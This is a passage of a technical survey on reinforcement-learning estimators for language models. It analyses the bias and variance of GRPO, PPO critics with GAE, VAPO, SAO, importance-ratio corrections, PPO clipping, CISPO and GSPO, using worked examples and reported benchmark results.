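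HA-DW also changes the objective, so these gains do not show that the bias in mixed groups was limiting GRPO's performance. With $G=4$ and a fixed reference accuracy of 0.5, the formula for $h'(p)$ gives very hard and very easy prompts 1.35 times the weight of a prompt at $p=0.5$, compared with 1.07 times for GRPO. The extra weight on hard prompts could explain the improvement by itself. An ablation with the reference fixed at 0.5 achieved more than half of the full method's gain on the 4-billion-parameter model, with an average mathematics accuracy of 47.8%.

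### Whether the changed objective matters

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of $h$ is important. With a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ is equivalent to maximizing $p$. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve them all, every such objective is highest when every pass rate is 1. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar results given enough data. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to $p$ itself, though they accept that the choice may affect how training proceeds.

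The argument depends on the model being able to solve every prompt. Suppose three kinds of prompt make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the data, and their correct answers are A, B and C. If the model cannot tell them apart, it must use the same answer probabilities for all three. Expected reward is highest when the model always answers A, which gives 40% accuracy. The arcsine objective is highest at probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give 38%, and the logarithm at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which give 34%. These two objectives lower overall accuracy but keep the model from failing completely on the rarer kinds, a tradeoff the developer may or may not want.

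A KL penalty also breaks the equivalence, even for a single prompt, because the best policy then balances reward against distance from the reference policy. For a reference pass rate of 0.2 and $\beta=2$, the best pass rate is 0.29 under the expected reward and 0.41 under the arcsine objective. In effect, GRPO applies a weaker penalty to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization changes GRPO's objective, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. Under the expected reward, the same subtraction leaves the objective unchanged.

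Real training runs also stop long before every pass rate reaches 1, so the weights influence which prompts improve first. Okonkwo and colleagues tested this by choosing prompts with pass rates near a fixed target. Favouring easier prompts made the model solve them more reliably but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Favouring harder prompts increased that share, until too few groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. Selecting prompts this way changes the weights far more than GRPO's normalization does at $G=8$.

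The most direct evidence suggests that the normalization has a small effect. ScaleRL, a study of large-scale training, compared normalizing by group and batch standard deviations in experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues report that it found the batch version "slightly superior" in both efficiency and final performance.

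## PPO's critic and the bias it brings

RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, whereas PPO uses its critic's predictions to give each token its own. But the critic's errors can then bias the expected gradient, unlike errors in an ordinary baseline.

### From value predictions to advantages

Let $V_t$ be the true expected reward given the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and $\hat V_t$ the critic's prediction of it. The change in the prediction when token $t$ arrives, plus any reward $r_t$ paid at that token, is the temporal-difference residual:

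$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t.$$

The critic's prediction after the last token is 0. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end, the residual of the last token is $R-\hat V_T$, and every other residual is a change in the critic's prediction. With an exact critic, the average residual of a token is its true advantage.

PPO usually combines these residuals by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds up the residuals from token $t$ onward with fading weights, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1:

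$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Most of the predictions cancel. With a single final reward, what remains is

$$\hat A_t=-\hat V_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\hat V_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is $R-\hat V_t$, the actual reward minus a baseline. At $\lambda=0$ it is $\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t$ for every token but the last, so the critic's next prediction replaces the reward. Using a prediction in place of an outcome is called bootstrapping, and a smaller $\lambda$ means more of it. Bootstrapping usually lowers the variance because a prediction does not depend on how the rest of this response turned out.

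Schulman and colleagues developed the method for simulated walking robots and discounted later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. They note that $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, while $\lambda<1$ does so only if the critic is wrong. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma=1$, so only $\lambda$ can introduce bias in these two ways.

### A wrong critic on two tokens

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and B otherwise. We set $\theta=0$, so both are equally likely. The finished response is correct 60% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B, and $\theta$ has no effect on the second token. The exact gradient is $(0.6-0.4)\times0.25=0.05$. The score of the first token is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

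The table gives the mean and variance of the gradient estimate from one response, for three critics.

| Predictions at the start, after A, after B | Mean, $\lambda=0$ | Variance, $\lambda=0$ | Mean, $\lambda=1$ | Variance, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 (exact) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 (wrong after A) | −0.025 | 0.0056 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 (wrong at the start) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

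With an exact critic, $\lambda=0$ is ideal because A always gets an advantage of 0.1 and B −0.1, whatever the second token is. The second critic's prediction after A is too low. At $\lambda=0$, A then gets −0.2 and B gets −0.1, so the average update makes the better token less probable. At $\lambda=1$ this error has no effect, because the prediction after the first token isn't used in that token's advantage. The third critic's prediction at the start is far too high, which raises the variance at both settings but adds no bias.

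The general rule follows from tracking the critic's error $e_t=\hat V_t-V_t$ through the formula for $\hat A_t$. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, show that the expected advantage of a token misses its true value by

$$-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_{t+k}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The error $e_t$ depends only on the tokens before position $t$, so it disappears from the expected gradient, like any baseline. The later errors $e_{t+k}$ can depend on which token the policy chose at $t$, and they leave a bias of

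$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e_{t+k}\,s_t\Big].$$

In the example this is $0.5\times(-0.3)\times0.5=-0.075$ at $\lambda=0$, which is the gap between 0.05 and −0.025. Hu and colleagues also bound the error of the advantage, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 their bound approaches twice the critic's largest error for every $\lambda<1$. This overstates the problem for the gradient, whose bias goes to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

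The bias also depends on how the critic's errors are distributed. If all responses have the same length, a critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere causes no bias, because the error does not favour one token over another. If lengths vary, the same error does cause bias, because a token that ends the response is followed by the real reward, while a token that continues it is followed by another prediction. If the critic's predictions for unfinished responses are too low, stopping therefore looks better than it is.

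### Long responses and VAPO

Such critics are common in practice because developers often initialize the critic from the reward model, which has learned to grade complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with ordinary PPO and a critic initialized this way. The model scored 5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Its responses became drastically shorter, and it began to answer without reasoning. They blame the critic's initialization, and the bias toward stopping would also shorten responses.

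Long responses create a second problem. With the usual $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ in the advantage of a token 100 tokens before the end. Almost all of an early token's advantage therefore comes from the critic. If the critic trains on targets computed with the same $\lambda$, it also learns mostly from its own predictions.

VAPO keeps the critic and changes how it is trained and used. Before the policy starts to learn, the critic trains on the actual rewards of responses from a fixed policy. During training its targets use $\lambda=1$, so it never bootstraps from itself. The policy's advantages use a $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $l$:

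$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the estimate's horizon as a fraction of the response length. Yue and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.05$, which gives $\lambda=0.998$ for a response of 10,000 tokens. The estimate still bootstraps heavily, because the reward's weight at the first token is about $e^{-20}$, or two parts in a billion.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
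| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| With the same $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| With a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | 45 |
| DAPO (critic-free) | 50 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The critic's training matters far more than any other change tested in VAPO. VAPO's lead over DAPO comes only partly from the critic, because VAPO also adds a supervised loss on correct responses. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54, still ahead of DAPO.

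### Token-level credit and the shared advantage

Suppose the expected reward of a 200-token response stays at 0.5 up to token 40, which is a decisive step in the argument and lifts it to 0.95. The response turns out correct. The advantages depend on the method, even with an exact critic:

| Method | Token 30 | Token 40 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, $\lambda=0$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| GAE, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
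| GAE, $\lambda=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One advantage for all tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even at $\lambda=1$, where the critic is only a baseline, tokens after the decisive step get almost no credit because the critic already predicts success.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls the shared advantage a fundamental failure of credit assignment, because filler and crucial steps get equal credit. That is true of a single response. Over many responses, filler appears in both good and bad ones, so its credit averages out, and the expected gradient is the same as with an exact critic. The shared advantage does increase the variance of the gradient estimate, so training needs more samples.

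They also stacked the gradient contributions of the responses in a group and measured how many directions they effectively span. While a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, the number stayed near two for groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. They suggest that the shared advantage is partly responsible, but they did not measure this for PPO, so it is unclear whether a critic would change the number.

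### Is GRPO biased over several turns?

An agent that runs a command, reads the result and runs another may earn a reward after each turn. Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO is biased here. Let $P_h$ be the rewards already received before turn $h$, $V_h$ the expected reward still to come, and $V_1$ the expected total at the start. GRPO subtracts an estimate of $V_1$ from the total reward, whereas the true advantage compares only future rewards with $V_h$. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the difference between the two is

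$$P_h+V_h-V_1.$$

Mishra and colleagues say this bias grows linearly with the turn number and conclude that GRPO is inherently a single-turn method. Hu and colleagues find the same mismatch between $V_h$ and $V_1$, but prove that the gradient is unbiased when $\gamma=1$.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the advantage and the other concerns the gradient. Every term in $P_h+V_h-V_1$ is fixed before the model acts in turn $h$, so the expression works as a baseline, as do the rewards already received. Schulman and colleagues proved more generally that subtracting any function of the earlier states and actions leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

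The mean of $P_h+V_h-V_1$ is zero at every turn, because rewards received plus rewards still expected average to the expected total. So the difference does not grow linearly on average either. For example, an agent that expects one point per turn for ten turns has, on average, received five points before turn 6 and expects five more.

In a two-turn example, each turn earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a separate logit controls success in turn 2. The expected total reward is 1, and the exact gradient with respect to that logit is 0.25.

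| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | True advantage in turn 2 | Group advantage | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success | Failure | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The group advantage is 0.5 too high or too low in every row, but the estimates still average 0.25 after either outcome of turn 1. With the true advantage, every estimate would be 0.25. The errors again add variance. Leaving past rewards out of the return, as the token-level policy gradient does, would remove that variance in this example.

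The result fails when the objective discounts later rewards, because the undiscounted total gives those rewards too much weight. Hu and colleagues show that the gradient is then biased. The result also fails under PPO's clipped objective, which treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a shift in the advantage can matter once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the samples. Hu and colleagues prove that a standard guarantee of steady improvement no longer covers group advantages under clipping, though performance need not fall as a result. Part of their argument also rests on a term that is the same for every candidate policy and so cannot affect which policy the update selects.

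### One response per prompt

A critic also removes the need for groups, which is useful when responses take very different amounts of time. A group cannot enter training until its slowest response is finished, and by then the others may come from an outdated policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAO, which samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. SAO's developers used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

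Much of SAO concerns the critic. It pretrains the critic on a large set of responses, updates it twice for every policy update, and freezes its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. When an agent's transcript includes tool output, GAE skips that output and links the model's last token before it to the model's first token after it. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), is motivated by SAO's dependence on pretraining, because without pretraining the critic starts uncalibrated and errors in GAE become the main difficulty.

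Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both used batches of 128 responses and the same rule for discarding outdated tokens.

| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

With one critic update per policy update, the BeyondAIME score fell to 69.8, below GRPO's. Training all of the critic's layers lowered the AIME 2025 score to 90.6 but barely changed the BeyondAIME score. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards gave 79.8 on AIME 2025, slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning (80.4). That run therefore probably failed for reasons beyond a noisier baseline.

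After 400 steps, two versions that gave all the tokens in an agent's turn the same advantage scored 60.5 and 62.8 on BeyondAIME, compared with 66.8 for token-level advantages.

### Direction, noise and batch size

VAPO and SAO each beat a critic-free method, but each comparison used a single batch size. This is a serious gap because a larger batch reduces variance but not bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) varied the batch size and the amount of bootstrapping together.

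They measure estimators by direction instead of mean squared error, since optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient. The choice matters in the two-token example. With the critic that underrates A, the estimate from one response has a lower mean squared error at $\lambda=0$ (0.011) than at $\lambda=1$ (0.06), even though the $\lambda=0$ estimate points the wrong way on average.

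Their account needs two numbers for each estimator. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average and the exact gradient $g$. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-response estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. (For GRPO, whose responses share a baseline, they compute it from whole groups.) For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the exact gradient is approximately

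$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The numerator comes from the average estimate, whose component along $g$ is $c$ times its length. The denominator comes from noise, which lengthens the batch estimate by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$ but on average adds nothing along $g$. As the batch grows, the cosine rises toward $c$ but does not exceed it.

A critic-based estimator with lower alignment and lower noise can therefore win with small batches and lose with large ones. Write $\kappa$ for the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's. The two cosines are then equal at a batch size of

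$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\kappa\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{\kappa-1}.$$

As an invented example, suppose GRPO has alignment $c=1$ and noise scale $\nu=1{,}600$, while PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=400$. Then $\kappa=(1/0.8)^2=1.5625$, and the crossover is at $B^*=(1{,}600-1.5625\times400)/0.5625\approx1{,}733$ responses. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.24 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.93 for GRPO. If PPO bootstraps less, so that its alignment rises to 0.95 and its noise scale to 800, the crossover rises to about 6,600.

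GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of exactly 1 on fresh samples, because subtracting the group mean only shortens the expected gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation can lower the alignment, since it changes how much weight each prompt gets.

### How variance grows with length

Longer responses should favour the critic, and Wei and colleagues derive a bound that suggests how much. Consider plain REINFORCE over $H$ actions with a total reward between 0 and 1, and suppose the expected squared score of each action is at most $C$. The reward is at most 1, so the variance is at most the expected squared length of the summed scores. Scores at different positions are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths simply add up:

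$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\le\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}s_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2\le CH.$$

If each action instead earns its own reward and the total can grow with $H$, squaring the total multiplies the bound by another $H^2$, making it proportional to $H^3$. This extra factor doesn't apply to language models with one bounded reward.

The noise scale is then at most $CH/\|g\|^2-1$, which grows linearly in $H$ only if the gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer. The bound doesn't cover bootstrapped advantages, group baselines or losses that average over tokens. It is a reason to expect longer tasks to need larger batches, but we can't use it to predict where PPO and GRPO cross.

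### Results by task and by λ

The experiments comprise more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pendulum (swing up a pole) and HalfCheetah (make a simulated animal run) | DeepScaleR problems | Tasks solved by running commands |
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
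| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO and GRPO maximized the same objective but differed in how they estimated advantages. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO usually 16. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these values give the actual reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first token, so $\alpha=0.1$ means heavy bootstrapping and $\alpha=1.5$ means light bootstrapping.

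The language-model critics were pretrained and also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. Using this information in a baseline adds no bias, because the policy's next token cannot depend on information the policy did not receive. In mathematics, withholding the solution from the critic changed benchmark averages by at most 0.3 points.

The next table shows which method was ahead as the batch grew. "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led by more than two standard errors at 256 and every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led from 256 on, and the two were level at the largest size. "PPO" means PPO still led at the largest size.

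| Task | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO |
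| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO | PPO |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO in almost all cases, but it overtakes lightly bootstrapped PPO only in the shorter control tasks. It generally overtakes PPO later when there are more actions. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also removed bootstrapping by setting $\lambda=1$, and scores stayed within 0.004 of those for $\alpha=1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. In these tasks, at least, most of the critic's benefit comes from serving as a baseline at each step, which causes no bias.

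For the language models, the average test scores were:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
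| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With heavy bootstrapping, mathematics scores level off about a point or two below the others, as expected if its alignment limits them. SAO's lead over GRPO on agent tasks with batches of 128 also fits this pattern.

The standard errors on the terminal results understate the uncertainty, because each result comes from one training run and the errors reflect only repeated evaluations of the same model. At a batch size of 512, $\alpha=1.5$ scored 1.3 points higher than $\alpha=0.5$ on the test benchmarks but 4.3 points lower on held-out tasks of the kind used in training, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

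To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues estimated the exact gradient in the control tasks from about two million trajectories per checkpoint. The cosine formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

GRPO's noise scale rose with the number of actions, though not in proportion. In HalfCheetah it was 144 for 5 actions, 1,949 for 25 and 4,032 for 200. In Pendulum it was 13, 447 and 533 for the same numbers of actions. The gap between the two tasks has no single cause, because they differ in dynamics and rewards as well as in complexity.

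No comparable test exists for the language models in the study. Huang and colleagues measured gradient noise while training a 4-billion-parameter model and found more with PPO than with GRPO. A critic, particularly a poorly trained one, may therefore not reduce noise as the explanation requires.

### Whether the critic pays for itself

Training a critic uses compute that could generate more responses. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time of each run, including critic updates. For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and batches of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with batches of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run and used less GPU time than every run with larger batches.

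These figures exclude the critic's pretraining, which was shared by all PPO runs on the same task. For terminal agents, it took about 50 GPU-hours. Adding all of it to the small run raises that run's total to 141 GPU-hours, still well below 342.

A more serious limitation is that every run on a task had the same number of updates, so a larger batch always meant more compute. GRPO with batches of 128 responses could have trained for about four times as many updates using the same compute as its 512-response run. The study did not test whether it would then have matched PPO.

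## Importance ratios, clipping and training on older samples

The estimators described so far assume responses from the current policy, so they need a new batch after every update. Generating long responses is slow, and extra hardware does little to speed up a single response because the model generates one token at a time. Developers therefore generate a large batch and make several updates with it, by splitting it into mini-batches or going through it more than once. From the second update on, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the responses.

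### The surrogate objective

Importance sampling turns an average over one distribution into a weighted average over another. For a single prompt,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\,r(x,y)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The derivative of $\rho(y)$ is $\rho(y)\,s(y)$, so the gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho(y)\,r(x,y)\,s(y)]$. This equals the exact gradient however far $\theta$ has moved.

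PPO and GRPO use a ratio for each token instead. Leaving aside clipping and GRPO's division by length, they maximize the surrogate objective

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,A_t\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where the advantages $A_t$ stay fixed while the policy trains on the batch. The gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\sum_t\rho_tA_ts_t]$. At the first update every ratio is 1, and this is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages $A_t$. An implementation that makes only one update per batch could therefore leave the ratios out. At later updates the surrogate's gradient and the exact gradient separate.

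### Why the exact correction is too noisy

The exact weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, $\rho(y)=\prod_t\rho_t$. Each ratio averages 1 over the old policy's choice of token. If its variance is $u$ at every position, the mean square of each factor is $1+u$, and the variance of the product is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\rho(y)\big)=(1+u)^T-1.$$

| Response length | Typical change per token 1% ($u=0.0001$) | Typical change per token 10% ($u=0.01$) |
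|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $1.6\times10^{43}$ |

If each token's ratio is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the product of the ratios over a typical 1,000-token response is about 0.007, even though the average weight is 1. Rare responses account for most of that average, and an ordinary batch may contain none of them. The variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length, which Zhou and colleagues call the curse of horizon. They note that a token's correction needs only the ratios up to that token. This is true if $A_t$ is the current policy's advantage, but an advantage based on the observed final reward also depends on the tokens the old policy sampled later.

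### What token-level ratios leave out

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability, and B always leads to a reward of 0.5. After A, the reward is 1 if the second token is right, which has probability $q$, and 0 otherwise. The old policy had $q=0.48$. An earlier update on the same batch has raised $q$ to 0.52 without changing the first token's probabilities. The table gives the values needed to compute the gradient for A's logit.

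| Response | Old probability | Reward | Score of first token | First token's ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.24 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.083 |
| A, wrong | 0.26 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.923 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The average is $0.130-0.125=0.005$ with full ratios, which is the exact gradient, but $0.120-0.125=-0.005$ with only the first token's ratio. The surrogate therefore makes A less probable, although A has become the better choice. All the ratios are close to 1, so PPO's usual clipping would not prevent this.

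The first token's weight leaves out how the current policy would continue, and the second token's weight leaves out how often the current policy would reach that point. If A's probability had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.55, the surrogate's gradient for the second token would be 91% of the exact one. With token-level ratios, a baseline still adds no bias, because $\rho_ts_t$ averages to zero over the old policy's choice of token.

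Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, treat the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the exact one. Write each ratio as $1+d_t$. Then

$$\prod_t(1+d_t)=1+\sum_t d_t+\sum_{i<j}d_i\,d_j+\dots$$

Keeping only $1+\sum_td_t$ gives the token-level gradient. The discarded products $d_id_j$ are second-order in the objective, but differentiating them leaves terms with a single $d$, so the error in the gradient is first-order, as in the two-token example. The number of these products grows with the square of the response length, so the approximation may be poor even when each token's ratio changes little. As a rough guide, it is good for a typical response when $T\,u$ is well below 1. For 1,000 tokens, $T\,u$ is 0.1 when ratios change by 1% and 10 when they change by 10%.

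Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting bias for GRPO. Let $m$ be the number of updates per batch, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty and $\pi_{\min}$ a lower limit on the policy's probabilities. The squared bias has two parts, of order

$$\frac{m^2\eta^2}{\pi_{\min}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta^2m^2\eta^2}{\pi_{\min}^3}.$$

The first term comes from using token ratios instead of their product, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which GRPO computes on old samples without an importance ratio. Larger groups reduce the variance but don't reduce either term. According to the bound, doubling the updates per batch at most doubles the order of the bias. The bound is little help in estimating the bias's actual size, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\pi_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-5}$, so $1/\pi_{\min}^3$ is at least $10^{15}$.

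### Which tokens lose their gradient

PPO limits how far a batch can move the policy by clipping. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. When the minimum selects a clipped value, the objective is flat in $\theta$ and the token contributes no gradient.

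| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio within the range | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Keeps its gradient | Keeps its gradient | Loses its gradient |
| Negative advantage | Loses its gradient | Keeps its gradient | Keeps its gradient, with no limit on the weight |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the policy has moved the token's probability past the clipping range in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and can reverse the change. The removed gradients would therefore all have pushed probabilities further from their values under the old policy, so removing them biases the update toward staying near that policy.

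In the one-logit example with an old pass rate of 0.2, a correct response has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.2. Once the pass rate reaches 0.25, a correct response has a ratio of 1.25 and clipping removes its gradient. Wrong responses have a ratio of 0.94 and still contribute, but the expected update is 0.0375, a fifth of the exact gradient of 0.1875. Above a pass rate of 0.36, clipping also removes the gradient from wrong responses, so the batch has no further effect.

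Clipping does not guarantee that ratios stay within the clipping range. A single large step can move a ratio past the boundary, where the objective is flat and provides no gradient to bring it back. Tokens also share parameters, so gradients from other tokens can keep changing a token's ratio even when its own gradient is zero.

### Keeping every token with CISPO

Because the limits apply to ratios, a rare token reaches them after a smaller absolute change in probability than a common one. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, and one with probability 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches it, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

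*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, attributes GRPO's poor performance in its early experiments to clipping. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed their gradient after the first update on each batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these words contributed no gradient to most of the updates. Raising the upper limit, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, helped less in that setting.

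MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits the weight and keeps the gradient. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t\,s_t,$$

where the optimizer treats the weight as a constant. In the one-logit example at a pass rate of 0.25, with the upper limit at 1.2, the expected update is 0.1815, or 97% of the exact gradient. The drawback appears as training on the batch continues. At a pass rate of 0.5, where PPO's update is zero, CISPO still pushes upward with 0.146. It removes much of the bias from clipping and also the brake that clipping provides.

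MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics. CISPO outperformed both on AIME 2024 after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half as many steps.

### One ratio per response with GSPO

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also from the Qwen team, objects to token-level ratios for a different reason. It argues that an importance weight needs many samples to correct a distribution, whereas GRPO has only one token from each next-token distribution. But an importance weight is correct on average even for one sample, and training averages over many responses. Token-level ratios are biased because they leave out the ratios of the other tokens in the response.

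Their principle is that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward. GSPO gives each response of length $l$ one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$\bar\rho(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{l}\rho_t\Big)^{1/l}=\rho(y)^{1/l}.$$

GSPO clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. The geometric mean keeps the variance under control, but it is not the exact importance weight. In the GSPO paper's experiments, the clipping limits were $1-0.0003$ and $1+0.0004$, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. For a response of 10,000 tokens, a geometric mean of 1.0004 corresponds to a full ratio of about 55. The exact correction would multiply that response's gradient by 55, while GSPO multiplies it by 1.0004. In practice, GSPO corrects almost nothing, and its ratio mainly determines which responses contribute to an update. GSPO also divides by response length, as GRPO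 does, so it has the same length bias.

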